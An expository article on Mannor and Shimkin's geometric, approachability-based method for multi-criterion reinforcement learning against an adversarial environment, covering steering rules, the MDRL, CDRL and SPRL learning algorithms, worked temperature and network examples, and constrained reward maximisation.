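# Mannor and Shimkin's geometric approach to multi-criterion reinforcement learning

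## Stating the goal as a target set and testing whether it can be reached

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It gradually adjusts its choices to increase its reward. Many practical tasks involve several such numbers. For example, a communication network operator cares about bandwidth and lost data, and a greenhouse controller must manage temperature and humidity. The electrical engineers Shie Mannor and Nahum Shimkin developed a method for such tasks. They outlined it in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, a 2001 NIPS paper, and presented it in full in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In their setting, the agent does not initially know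 how its environment works, and part of that environment may behave arbitrarily.

### The model and the goal

At each step the agent receives a reward vector, with one number for each objective. The designer chooses a set of such vectors, called the target set T. The agent's task is to make the average reward vector, the mean of all reward vectors received so far, converge to T.

Mannor and Shimkin model the environment as a stochastic game, a process with finitely many states and two players. Both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The two actions determine the reward vector and the probability of each next state. One player is the agent, and the other, the adversary, represents everything that may act arbitrarily, including other agents, shifts in nature, and the effects of hidden variables. The model gives the adversary no reward of its own because the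 analysis needs no assumption about its aims. The adversary may follow any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions based only on what has happened so far. The target set T is approachable if the agent has a policy under which the distance between the average reward vector and T goes to zero with probability 1, whatever the adversary does.

Mannor and Shimkin prefer to state the goal as a region, rather than use the more common method of maximising a weighted sum of the objectives, because engineering requirements are often given as bounds. In their network example, a service contract sets a minimum for the available bandwidth (the Minimal Cell Rate) and a maximum for the fraction of data cells lost (the Cell Loss Ratio). The target set is then all pairs of bandwidth and loss that meet both limits, which form a rectangle open on one side.

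A weighted sum represents such a contract poorly. Suppose the floor is 10 megabits per second, the ceiling is 1% loss, and the designer scores each outcome as bandwidth minus twice the loss percentage. An outcome of 11 megabits with 0.8% loss meets both guarantees and scores 9.4. An outcome of 15 megabits with 2% loss breaks the ceiling but scores 11. A heavier penalty on loss would reverse this ranking, but under any fixed weights, enough extra bandwidth makes up for a violation. A region can also express requirements that depend on each other, such as a contract that allows more loss at higher cell rates. It doesn't express any preference among the points inside it, so the basic problem is to satisfy constraints, and maximising a reward needs an extension.

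### Blackwell's condition and the steering rule

Whether an agent can reach a given region depends on the game, so it makes sense to answer this for an agent that knows the rules before asking how one might learn them. The theory dates from the 1950s, when Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied a game with no changing state, in which two players face the same choice repeatedly and each pair of actions yields a vector. When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem gives the exact thresholds a player can secure in one step. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, point out that simple counterexamples show this one-step guarantee does not extend to forcing a vector payoff into a target set, which is why Blackwell's theory concerns the average over time.

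Shimkin and Shwartz (1993), in *Guaranteed Performance Regions in Markovian Systems with Competing Decision Makers*, extended the theory to stochastic games, and Mannor and Shimkin build on their version. Take any point x outside T at which the average reward vector might stand. Let C_x be a point of T closest to x, and let u_x be the vector of length 1 that points from x to C_x. This is the steering direction. Now draw the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that passes through C_x at right angles to u_x. The separating condition is that for every such x the agent has a policy π(x) with

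(φ(π(x),σ) − C_x)·u_x ≥ 0 for every policy σ of the adversary.

Here φ(π(x),σ) is the average reward vector over one cycle: the expected total reward between two visits to a fixed reference state, divided by the expected number of steps between them. The dot is the inner product, so the left-hand side measures how far the cycle's average lies beyond the hyperplane. The condition holds if the agent can make the next cycle's average land on the hyperplane or on the side opposite x, no matter how the adversary plays.

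The resulting steering rule has the agent check the average reward vector whenever the process returns to the reference state. If the vector is a point x outside T, the agent plays π(x) until the next return. If the vector is in T, the agent may choose any actions until the next return.

The reason this works is easiest to see in Blackwell's game, where every step is a cycle. Let d be the distance from the average to T after n steps, and let K be a bound on the distance between any reward vector and the current closest point C. The next average gives weight n/(n+1) to the old average and 1/(n+1) to the new reward vector. Its squared distance to C therefore has three terms: the old d² multiplied by n²/(n+1)², a term of at most K²/(n+1)² from the new vector, and a cross term that the separating condition makes zero or negative in expectation. Multiplying through by (n+1)² shows that n²d² grows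 by at most K² per step in expectation, so after n steps its expected value is at most nK² and the root-mean-square distance is at most K/√n. Shimkin and Shwartz prove their theorem from the same kind of inequality, applied from one cycle to the next. For repeated games, Lee and colleagues give a bound of 2L/√n, where L is the greatest possible length of a payoff vector.

This argument requires only that T have a closest point, as every closed set does. The separating condition is therefore sufficient for any closed target set, convex or not.

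When the state can change, the argument also requires that the process keep returning to a reference state. Mannor and Shimkin assume that the expected square of the return time stays below a fixed bound for all policies of both players and every starting state. The agent can then change its steering direction regularly, at these returns. Each cycle between returns is short compared with the time already elapsed, so a single cycle moves the average less and less. The assumption also ensures that what the agent can guarantee does not depend on where it starts. In a finite game, one can verify the assumption by checking that the reference state remains reachable from every state under every pair of deterministic stationary policies (those that fix one action for each state).

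Shimkin and Shwartz use a queue as their example. Whenever the queue has emptied, a server chooses between slow, free service and fast, costly service, while the customers, acting as the adversary, decide whether to join a queue that already has someone in it. Even slow service outpaces arrivals, so the queue keeps emptying, and the empty queue can serve as the reference state. The assumption is still restrictive. If the adversary could trap the agent permanently in one part of the state space, the guarantees would depend on the starting state, and Mannor and Shimkin say tight conditions for that case are extremely hard to obtain. They also mention a weaker version, in which each player only needs to have some policy that forces a return to the reference state, but it makes the result more complicated.

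### The test for convex sets

The separating condition has a simpler form that uses scalar rewards. For a fixed direction u, replacing each reward vector m with the number u·m gives the projected game, in which the agent tries to make the long-run average of u·m large and the adversary tries to make it small. The value of this game, v(u), is the highest average that the agent can guarantee. The separating condition holds at a point x outside T exactly when v(u_x) ≥ C_x·u_x, and the agent can then use its optimal stationary policy in the projected game for u_x as π(x). This method again uses weighted sums, with the entries of u_x as weights, but the weights now change as the average reward vector moves.

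If T is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, the hyperplane at C_x has all of T on its far side. C_x is then the point of T with the smallest u_x·m, and the test becomes

v(u) ≥ the smallest value of u·m over points m of T, for every unit vector u.

(Strictly this is an infimum, and where u·m has no lower limit on T the direction passes automatically. In the network example this covers every direction that would push bandwidth down.)

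For convex sets the test is also necessary. If it fails in some direction u, the adversary can play its optimal policy in that projected game and keep the long-run average of u·m at or below v(u). At every point of T, u·m exceeds v(u) by at least a fixed gap, so the average reward vector stays away from T permanently. A convex target set is therefore either approachable, or the adversary can exclude the agent from it.

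*An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (Shimkin, 2018) states an equivalent condition for repeated games. A closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for each randomised action of the adversary, the agent has a reply that puts the expected reward vector in the set. For this condition, the agent can choose its reply knowing the randomised action, so it does not need one reply that works against all of them.

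### A worked example: regulating a temperature

Mannor and Shimkin illustrate steering with a temperature controller that can switch on either a cooler or a heater. Suppose, using numbers chosen here for illustration, that the target for the average temperature is 18 to 22 degrees. The cooler produces a reading between 10 and 15 degrees, and the heater produces one between 25 and 32. The adversary, such as the weather, picks the exact reading within the range. The state never changes, and because there is only one objective, the only unit vectors are +1 and −1.

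In direction +1, the reward is the temperature. The heater guarantees 25, which exceeds the smallest value in the target, 18. In direction −1, the reward is minus the temperature. The cooler guarantees −15, which exceeds the smallest value over the target, −22. The test holds in both directions, so the target is approachable.

A fixed mixture of the two devices still fails. Let p be the heater's share of the steps. If the adversary always picks the lowest readings, the average is 25p + 10(1 − p), which reaches 18 only if p is at least 0.533. If it always picks the highest, the average is 32p + 15(1 − p), which stays at or below 22 only if p is at most 0.412, so no share meets both conditions. For any known weather, some share would work. For instance, with the heater always at 30 and the cooler always at 12, a heater share of 4/9 gives exactly 20. Known weather amounts to having no adversary,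 and Mannor and Shimkin note that a stationary policy then always suffices for an approachable set. With an adversary, the agent has to react to the average so far.

The steering rule is to cool when the average is above 22, heat when it is below 18, and choose freely in between. Here is one possible run.

| Step | Average before | Device | Reading | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | heater (free choice) | 30 | 30 |
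| 2 | 30, too high | cooler | 12 | 21 |
| 3 | 21, in target | cooler (free choice) | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 18, in target | cooler (free choice) | 12 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 16.5, too low | heater | 30 | 19.2 |

The average leaves the target at step 4 and returns at step 5. Such excursions can recur, but they shrink because each new reading changes the average less. With these ranges, the average after n readings is at most 10/n degrees outside the target, or a hundredth of a degree after a thousand readings. Mannor and Shimkin observe that the agent only has to find out which device to use on each side of the target, whereas tuning a heater or cooler to run continuously would take much more knowledge of the process.

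In the greenhouse version, the agent must also control humidity, and the permitted humidity depends on the temperature. The idea is the same, but there is a continuous range of directions instead of two, and each direction may have a different policy.

Failing the test proves that a target cannot be approached only if the target is convex. Suppose the target in the same example includes the single point 30 as well as the interval from 18 to 22. The target point closest to an average of 27 is now 30, so the separating condition requires the agent to guarantee readings of at least 30, which the heater cannot do. The enlarged target fails the condition but is still approachable, since the agent can ignore the new point and steer to the old interval.

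Game theorists call a set that passes the separating test a B-set. According to *Approachability with Constraints* (2017), Hou (1971) and Spinat (2002) proved that every approachable set in a repeated game contains a B-set. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) states the theorem as an equivalence, in which a closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a B-set. This answers the question completely in principle, but one still has to find the right subset. Shimkin and Shwartz add that some nonconvex sets are neither approachable nor excludable.

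### Good averages and bad moments

An obvious objection is that a satisfactory long-run average does not guarantee that plants in a greenhouse ever get a satisfactory temperature. A controller that alternates between 12 and 30 degrees can achieve a good average even though the greenhouse is always too cold or too hot.

Mannor and Shimkin raise this point in 2001 and give a general answer in the longer paper. The designer can add a component to the reward vector that equals 1 whenever the reading is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise, then define the target set so that the average of this component must go to 0. This turns the requirement on single moments into another requirement on an average, so the theory applies unchanged.

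The reply correctly restates the demand but does not make it achievable. In the example, the cooler never gets above 15 and the heater never below 25, so no reading lies between 18 and 22. If that is the permitted range, the new component equals 1 at every step, so its average is 1 and no policy can reach the stricter target.

The goal is still unreachable if the permitted range is widened to 10 to 30. The adversary can make the reading 31 whenever the agent runs the heater and 10 whenever it runs the cooler. The agent then has to run the heater at least 38% of the time to keep the average at 18, and each of those readings exceeds the limit. When the game is known, the test at least reveals such conflicts in advance.

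Even when the stricter target is approachable, violations may never stop. If they occur at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, for example, their share of all steps still goes to zero. Because every past step counts equally in the average, good behaviour much later can also offset a long bad spell. Mannor and Shimkin suggest a criterion that weights recent rewards more heavily, through a moving window or a discount, but leave it for further study.

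## Learning to steer toward a fixed target

The agent needs the transition probabilities and the rewards to compute the policies used by the steering rule. An agent that knows neither can still learn each policy by trial and error, because the reward in a projected game is a single number and ordinary learning algorithms apply. But with two or more objectives, the steering direction set by the average reward vector might never be exactly the same twice, so the agent would never practise any one policy long enough to learn it.

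### Why finitely many directions are enough

Mannor and Shimkin get around this by accepting a small error ε. The agent aims for T^ε, the set of all points within distance ε of the target set T. Let M be an upper bound on the length of the expected reward vector in any step. The designer fixes a finite list of unit vectors u_1, …, u_J, spaced so that every direction lies within ε/2M of one of them. Let π_j be the optimal policy in the projected game for u_j. When the average reward vector is at a point x outside T^ε, the agent plays the π_j whose u_j is closest to the true steering direction u_x.

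The average reward vector over a cycle, φ, has length at most M, so replacing u_x with u_j changes the inner product of φ with the direction by at most M × ε/(2M) = ε/2. This bound holds whatever the two players do, so the values of the two projected games also differ by at most ε/2.

It follows that the policy for one direction nearly serves the other. With π_j the agent guarantees v(u_j) in direction u_j, and therefore at least v(u_j) − ε/2 in direction u_x. That is at least v(u_x) − ε. If T meets the separating condition, v(u_x) is at least C_x·u_x, so

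(φ(π_j,σ) − C_x)·u_x ≥ −ε for every policy σ of the adversary.

The cycle's average may thus fall short of the hyperplane through C_x by up to ε. Enlarging the target to T^ε compensates for this error. The point of T^ε closest to x lies on the line from x to C_x, ε nearer to x than C_x is. The hyperplane through that point is also ε nearer to x, so the cycle's average no longer falls short. T^ε therefore meets the separating condition with only J policies.

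A convex set T is approachable exactly when the agent can approach every T^ε in this way, so the only loss is the precision ε. If the condition still holds after the designer shrinks T by ε, finitely many directions are enough to reach T itself.

The number of directions, J, is at most C(2M/ε)^k, where k is the number of objectives and C depends only on k. The first learning algorithm below needs directions spaced twice as finely, so its bound is C(4M/ε)^k. The bounds below use M = 1 and ε = 0.1 and leave out the factor C.

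| Objectives | (2M/ε)^k | (4M/ε)^k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 102,400,000 |

These upper bounds are loose. With two objectives the directions form a circle, and 63 evenly spaced directions achieve the coarser spacing. Some targets need fewer. In the network example the agent only steers toward more bandwidth and less loss, which is a quarter of the circle, so 16 directions are enough. But the number of directions still grows exponentially with k, and Mannor and Shimkin wrote in 2001 that this is in general unavoidable.

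### MDRL: one learner for each direction

Multiple Directions Reinforcement Learning (MDRL), which the 2001 paper calls Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning (MCRL), assigns a separate scalar learner to each direction on the list. A scalar learner is any algorithm that learns to earn a high average reward when the reward is a single number. The procedure is:

1. Choose the directions u_1, …, u_J and start one learner for each.
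2. At each return to the reference state, compute the average reward vector. If it lies in T^ε, act freely until the next return.
3. Otherwise, find the u_i closest to the steering direction and let its learner choose the actions until the next return. At each step, give that learner the reward u_i·m, where m is the reward vector just received.
4. Go back to step 2.

Half of the permitted error ε covers the gaps between directions, and the other half covers whatever error remains in the learners.

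The convergence proof relies on the list being finite, which guarantees that after some time the agent uses only the learners that it uses infinitely often. Each of these eventually comes within ε/2 of optimal. From then on, the agent is in effect following the steering rule with J good policies, and the weight of its early mistakes in the average shrinks to zero. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes, and the time can depend on the adversary's policy.

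In the basic version, a learner pauses whenever another one is in control. This wastes data, since one reward vector m determines the reward u_j·m for every direction u_j. All J learners can update at every step if they use an algorithm that can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. The best-known example is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

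Even so, the agent must store and run J learners. Kalathil, Borkar and Jain (2014), in *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs*, call the scheme "potentially computationally impractical in some scenarios". They also criticise Shimkin and Shwartz's original rule, from which MDRL takes its switching times, because it is slow when the process rarely returns to the reference state. Such returns are typically rare in large systems.

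Mannor and Shimkin pointed out in 2001 that the stored learners do have one advantage. The reward u_i·m does not depend on T, so the policy the agent learns for u_i doesn't either. A designer can change the target while the system is running, and the agent can keep using what it has learned. For example, if a greenhouse switches to a crop that needs drier air, the policies for lowering humidity are still the right ones. This works only for directions the agent has practiced enough, and a new target may require others.

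### What MDRL requires of its learners

MDRL's guarantee depends on a strong assumption about the learners. In the 2001 paper, a learner only had to achieve a long-run average reward within ε of the value of its game. In the 2004 paper, the learner's policy itself must become near-optimal, so that after enough time no behaviour of the adversary can push the expected reward per cycle more than ε below the value. The steering argument needs this stronger condition because the expected push must be in the right direction in every cycle, and a good long-run average can include long bad stretches offset by later good ones.

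Mannor and Shimkin acknowledge that the learners they knew of meet the stricter requirement only if the adversary keeps using all its actions. In an invented example that shows why, a greenhouse has two heaters. Heater A gives 27 degrees in calm weather and 8 in wind, while heater B always gives 25. In the projected game for raising the temperature, the value is 25, and only B guarantees it. If the adversary keeps the weather calm, the agent cannot find out what wind does to A, and its learner will probably settle on A. The agent then gets 27 degrees, more than the value, but its policy is far from optimal against an adversary that might later send wind.

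Mannor and Shimkin reply that an adversary that avoids some of its actions only makes the agent's task easier. That is true while the adversary keeps avoiding them, but MDRL is supposed to work against any adversary, including one that changes its behaviour late. Mannor and Shimkin leave the unrestricted case for further study. *Reinforcement Learning for Average Reward Zero-Sum Games* (Mannor, 2004) partly addresses this case with an algorithm for opponents that play some actions much less often than others. The algorithm converges to the correct action values given the opponent's observed play, which is weaker than optimality against play the agent has not yet seen.

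Later work suggests that the obstacle is a lack of information rather than a flaw in particular algorithms. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) present UCSG, an algorithm that earns close to the value of the game against an arbitrary opponent. But they have to control the opponent during training and make it play a best response to find a policy that is near-optimal in the worst case.

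### CDRL: one direction at a time

Current Direction Reinforcement Learning (CDRL) avoids the problem by asking less of its learner. For each ε there must be a fixed number of steps N(ε) such that the learner's expected average reward over those steps is at least the value minus ε, whatever the adversary does. The learner need not end up with a policy that is safe against everything. The agent proceeds in blocks of N(ε) steps:

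1. If the average reward vector is in T^ε, act freely for the whole block.
2. Otherwise, compute the exact steering direction u and hold it fixed for the block. Start a new learner with reward u·m and let it choose the actions.
3. At the end of the block, return to step 1.

In expectation, the average reward vector over a block falls short of the hyperplane through the closest point of T by at most ε, so it reaches the corresponding hyperplane for T^ε. Blackwell's argument then works as before, with blocks in place of steps. The method uses no list of directions, and the agent needs only one learner at a time however many objectives there are. Mannor and Shimkin note that the rate of convergence is uniform, meaning that it does not depend on the adversary's policy.

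Mannor and Shimkin propose R-MAX as the learner. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced this algorithm for stochastic games with one scalar reward. The agent keeps a model with an entry for each combination of a state, its own action and the adversary's action. At first it assumes that every combination gives the highest possible reward. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it and records what happens. Once it has seen a combination often enough, it replaces the assumed transition probabilities with observed frequencies and plans again.

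In the heater example, R-MAX would begin by assuming that heater A is excellent in wind. While the weather stayed calm, the agent could use A and earn 27. When wind came, it would earn less for a while, but each windy step would give it more data on A in wind, until it knew enough to switch to B. The adversary can keep the reward low only by giving the agent the information it needs to switch. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove more generally that an agent following the optimal policy in its optimistic model either earns nearly the optimal reward or has a good chance of learning something new. The number of steps needed is polynomial in the size of the game, in 1/ε, and in the mixing time, which is the time a good policy needs before its average reward comes close to its long-run level.

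A polynomial bound can still be very large. In R-MAX as published, an entry counts as known only after at least (4NTR/ε)³ observations, where N is the number of states, T the mixing time and R the maximum reward. With ten states, a mixing time of ten steps, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion observations per entry. An agent might do well with far fewer, but CDRL's guarantee depends on blocks as long as the proof requires. The designer also has to know N(ε) in advance, although it depends on properties of a game that the agent has yet to learn.

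Starting a new learner in every block discards useful knowledge. Mannor and Shimkin suggest keeping the estimated model from one block to the next. This suits R-MAX because the transition probabilities are the same in every projected game and only the direction of the reward changes.

A modified version reaches T itself. In block i the agent uses precision ε_i = 1/i and runs the learner for N(1/i) steps. The blocks get longer, so N must grow only polynomially in 1/ε for each new block to have less and less effect on the average. If N(1/i) = i², for example, the 100th block takes 10,000 steps, about 3% of the 338,350 steps taken by then. If N doubled from one block to the next, the latest block would always make up about half of the history, and the average could keep moving in and out of the target.

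### Better learners since 2004

Researchers have since found much faster learners that could replace R-MAX. They usually measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the agent's reward falls short of the value of the game. If regret after T steps grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, and N(ε) is of order 1/ε². Wei and colleagues achieve this rate if every state stays reachable whatever both players do. Under the weaker assumption that the agent can always find a way to reach any state, their bound is of order T^(2/3), which makes N(ε) of order 1/ε³. Jafarnia Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2024), in *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, obtain √T under the weaker assumption, but their bound is an average over a prior distribution of possible games, whereas CDRL needs a guarantee for the actual game. These results do not cover every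 game that Mannor and Shimkin's theory allows, because both assumptions require every state to be reachable, while the theory assumes only returns to a single reference state.

R-MAX, UCSG and the 2024 algorithm all build or sample a model of the game. In *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023) propose the first low-regret algorithm for such games that needs no model and controls only one player.

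R-MAX also has to observe the adversary's actions, which is unrealistic if the adversary stands for hidden variables. Without those observations, old experience can mislead the agent for a long time. If the agent could not tell wind from calm and averaged all of heater A's readings, then after 10,000 readings of 27, it would take 1,177 readings of 8 to bring the average below 25. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, prove that this kind of lag limits an earlier type of algorithm. They also give a new algorithm whose regret grows only like √K over K episodes, without observing the opponent's actions. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it applies to games that restart after a fixed number of steps, so it would need adapting for CDRL to use it in a continuing process.

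### SPRL: mixing ready-made policies

Sometimes the designer already has a few controllers, or policies, that might work, such as "heat" and "cool" in the temperature example. Specified Policies Reinforcement Learning (SPRL) chooses among these policies instead of learning new ones. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing them, so each trial of a poor machine costs money. In the adversarial version, an opponent can change the payoffs every round. Mannor and Shimkin suggest Exp3.1, one of the algorithms for this version that earn nearly as much on average as the best single machine would have earned.

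SPRL treats each policy as a machine in a bandit problem. The agent fixes the current steering direction u and starts a new bandit algorithm. In each round, the algorithm picks a policy, the agent follows it for K steps, and the algorithm receives the total reward in direction u as its payoff. After a set number of rounds, the agent computes a new direction. K must be large enough for a policy's expected reward to come close to its worst long-run average, whatever state it starts from. Otherwise the bandit algorithm might reject a good policy because of an unlucky starting state.

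The agent approaches T^ε if, for every point outside T, at least one of the given policies satisfies the separating condition. SPRL cannot make up for a missing policy, so in the temperature example it would fail with two heaters and no cooler. Each block lasts on the order of 1/ε³ steps, so halving ε makes the blocks about eight times as long. Mannor and Shimkin also suggest a hybrid in which the agent first learns policies for several directions and then uses SPRL to mix them.

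### Choosing an algorithm

All three algorithms assume regular returns to a reference state and a target set that meets the separating condition. They differ as follows.

| | MDRL | CDRL | SPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Learners that become near-optimal against any adversary | A learner with good expected reward within a known time N(ε) | Policies sufficient for the target, and a known K |
| Stores | J learners, exponential in the number of objectives | One learner at a time | The given policies and one bandit algorithm |
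| New direction | At returns to the reference state | Every N(ε) steps | After a fixed number of K-step trials |
| Guarantee | Approaches T^ε, at a rate that may depend on the adversary | Approaches T^ε at a uniform rate, or T itself with ε_i = 1/i | Approaches T^ε at a uniform rate, or T itself with a similar refinement |

If suitable controllers already exist, SPRL is the natural choice because the agent only has to compare a few options. Otherwise, MDRL makes sense for two or three objectives in an environment that keeps showing its full range of behaviour, especially if the target may change. With more objectives, or an adversary that may hold some actions back, CDRL has the sounder guarantee, though its blocks may be too long to be practical.

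### The greenhouse simulation

Mannor and Shimkin tested MDRL on the greenhouse problem. The agent chooses a curve of possible temperature and humidity combinations, for example by turning on a heater or a humidifier, and the adversary picks a point on that curve. No stationary policy can guarantee that the average reaches the target. The simulated adversary always tried to drive the average away from the target, and each reading included random noise with a variance of 1. The agent used nine directions, each with a version of Q-learning for games adapted to average rewards.

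The 2001 paper shows one run and the 2004 paper shows three, each of 100,000 steps. In all four, the average reward vector moved to the target and then stayed mostly on its edge. This is expected, because the agent steers only when the average is outside the target, while the adversary always pushes it outward. Mannor and Shimkin say that two directions, up and right, would have been enough for the 2001 run.

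The simulation shows that MDRL can succeed with far fewer directions than the theory requires. Even if nine directions are evenly spaced, the nearest one can be 20 degrees from the true steering direction. The finite-directions result then gives only a very weak guarantee, with an error bound of at least about 0.7M, where M is the maximum reward length.

The simulation is limited evidence for the method in general. It does not compare the method with any other, and Mannor and Shimkin did not run CDRL because MDRL already converged so quickly. The problem has only two objectives and, as they describe it, no state that changes from step to step, so it does not test how the algorithm performs when returns to a reference state are rare. The adversary was hostile from the start, so the simulation also does not test the case that is difficult for MDRL in theory, where the adversary holds back some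 of its actions until late.

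## Maximising one reward while keeping limits on the others

MDRL, CDRL and SPRL all require the designer to fix a target set in advance. This is awkward when one objective has no natural threshold. For example, a network operator may want as much bandwidth as possible with at most 1% loss. If the bandwidth floor is too low, the agent settles for less than it could get, and if it is too high, the target is unreachable. The best floor depends on the game, which the agent has yet to learn. In 2001, Mannor and Shimkin suggested that their method might be especially useful for such problems, because the policies it learns do not depend on the target. They developed this idea into an algorithm in 2004.

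### From one target to a nested family

Mannor and Shimkin replace the single target set with a continuously changing family of nested convex sets. The agent tries to approach the smallest set it can. In the simplest case, with one reward and no limits, the sets are the intervals [a, ∞), and the agent looks for the highest a it can guarantee.

With limits, let r be the average reward to maximise, and let c be the list of other averages, which must stay at or below the limits c̄. The problem "maximise r subject to c ≤ c̄" becomes the family

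T(ρ) = {(r, c) : r ≥ ρ and c ≤ c̄}.

Raising the floor ρ shrinks the set, so the smallest approachable set has the highest floor that the agent can guarantee, ρ*. Shimkin proved in *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints* (1994) that ρ* exists in zero-sum games where only one player must respect limits. The result requires that play regularly return to a reference state and that at least one policy meet the limits.

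In a small example with no adversary and no changing state, action A gives reward 4 at cost 1, action B gives reward 2 at cost 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.5. Always playing A breaks the limit, so the best single action is B, which earns 2. Playing each action half the time earns an average of 3 at an average cost of 0.5, and no policy can do better within the limit.

An agent that doesn't know ρ* cannot tell which way to move its average reward and cost. Suppose it has played A six times and B four times, so its average reward is 3.2 and its average cost is 0.6. If the floor is 3, the reward is already high enough and the agent should play B to reduce the cost. If the floor is 4, the closest point of the target is (4, 0.5). Reaching it mostly requires more reward, so the agent should play A.

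### How each direction caps the reward

The test for convex sets can be used to estimate ρ*. It requires that, for every direction u, v(u) is at least the smallest value of u·m on T(ρ). Each direction u = (u_r, u_c) has an entry u_r for the reward and entries u_c for the costs. Only directions with u_r ≥ 0 and no positive entry in u_c need checking. All others pass automatically, like the directions that would push bandwidth down in the network example.

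In a direction that matters, u·m is smallest at the corner of T(ρ), where the reward is at its floor and every cost is at its limit. The test is therefore v(u) ≥ u_r ρ + u_c·c̄. When u_r is positive, this rearranges to

ρ ≤ r_max(u) = (v(u) − u_c·c̄) / u_r.

Each direction with u_r ≠ 0 thus sets an upper bound on the floor ρ. The floor must satisfy the condition in every direction, so ρ* is the smallest of these bounds. Directions with u_r = 0 do not involve ρ and only test whether the agent can meet the limits.

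With one cost, a direction proportional to (1, −w) subtracts a penalty of w per unit of cost from the reward. The value is then the highest reward after the penalty, and the formula for the cap adds back the penalty on the allowed cost. Optimisation theorists call this Lagrangian duality. In the example, the reward after the penalty is 4 − w for A and 2 for B, so the cap is max(4 − w, 2) + 0.5w. Scaling a direction does not change its cap, so the table uses whole numbers instead of unit vectors.

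| Direction | Best action | Value | Cap on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | A | 3 | 3.5 |
| (1, −2) | A or B | 2 | 3 |
| (1, −4) | B | 2 | 4 |

The smallest upper bound is 3, the reward of the equal mixture. It occurs at the penalty that makes the two actions equally good. The agent prefers A at a lower penalty and B at a higher one, and in both cases the bound is above 3.

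If the list of directions left out (1, −2), the smallest cap would be 3.5, and the agent would aim for a reward of 3.5 at a cost of 0.5, which no policy can achieve. The agent would apply the steering rule with the other three directions and settle at a reward of about 3.4 and a cost of about 0.7. A coarse list can therefore make the agent break the limit, because it accepts some excess cost to get closer to a reward that is impossible within the limit.

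Errors in the value estimates also carry over to the caps, magnified by the division by u_r. As a unit vector, (1, −2) has u_r ≈ 0.45, so an error of 0.1 in its value moves the cap by about 0.22. For (1, −4), the same error moves the cap by about 0.41.

### The modified MDRL

The agent does not know v(u), but in MDRL it already has a learner for each direction, and each learner can keep an estimate of its game's value. The modified algorithm uses these estimates to work out a provisional target:

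1. Choose a direction at random and let its learner act until the next return to the reference state.
2. At the return, compute a cap from each value estimate and use the smallest one as the floor of the provisional target. If the average reward vector is inside this target, go to step 1. If it is outside, go to step 1 with a small probability δ.
3. Otherwise, steer toward the provisional target as in ordinary MDRL until the next return, then repeat step 2.

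Step 3 of the algorithm printed in the 2004 paper has a sign error. It computes the steering direction as the average reward vector minus the closest point of the target, but the definition used everywhere else in the paper is the closest point minus the average. An agent implemented with the printed sign would steer away from the target. The formula for the closest point has a similar error. Mannor and Shimkin index their sets by −ρ, so the reward coordinate should be the larger of r and minus the index, but the paper omits the minus sign before the index.

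The random choices in steps 1 and 2 are necessary because the provisional target depends on all the directions, including those in which the agent rarely steers. Ordinary MDRL can ignore a direction the agent never steers in, but here a wrong estimate in such a direction can keep the target wrong indefinitely. Suppose the agent in the example has only played B and estimates the value of (1, 0) as 2. The cap for that direction is then 2, and playing B forever satisfies the provisional target. Without exploration, the agent would never find out that A yields 4.

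Exploring in a randomly chosen direction may push the average the wrong way. Mannor and Shimkin set δ = ε/(3MN), where M bounds the length of the expected reward vector and N bounds the expected number of steps between returns. An exploratory cycle takes at most N steps on average, and each step adds an error on the order of M, so exploration moves the average by at most ε/3. The gaps between directions and the errors of the learners account for the other two thirds of ε.

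This makes exploration slow. With M = 1, N = 10 and ε = 0.1, the agent explores at one return in 300 while the average is outside the provisional target. If it has 16 directions, it tries each one at random once every 4,800 returns on average. Exploration is faster when the average is inside the provisional target, because the agent then explores in every cycle.

Some nested families don't require estimating the target. For example, if the designer wants the average to come as close as possible to one ideal point, the sets are balls around that point. The steering direction is the same for every ball, so ordinary MDRL works. Mannor and Shimkin add that, even beyond nested families, any method that correctly estimates the target in the long run can be combined with MDRL or CDRL. One such method is to learn a model of the game and calculate the target from it.

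### What the algorithm guarantees

For a constrained game, Mannor and Shimkin state that the long-run average reward is at least ρ* − ε and that each cost exceeds its limit by at most ε. They derive this from their general theorem on nested sets, but that theorem gives a slightly weaker bound on the reward, because it allows an error of ε in each value and the caps magnify that error by 1/u_r. The agent can still get as close to ρ* as the designer wishes, but a given accuracy requires a smaller ε.

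The guarantee also depends on three properties of the value estimates:

- In the long run, an estimate is at most ε/3 below the true value. Otherwise the agent would settle for too little.
- The estimate converges, so that the provisional target stops moving.
- The learned policy eventually earns at least the estimate minus ε/3 per cycle against the adversary's actual play. Otherwise the agent would aim for a reward that its policies cannot deliver.

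An estimate may be higher than the true value if the adversary never uses its most damaging actions, because the agent can then aim for more. This happens in the two-heater example when the weather is permanently calm.

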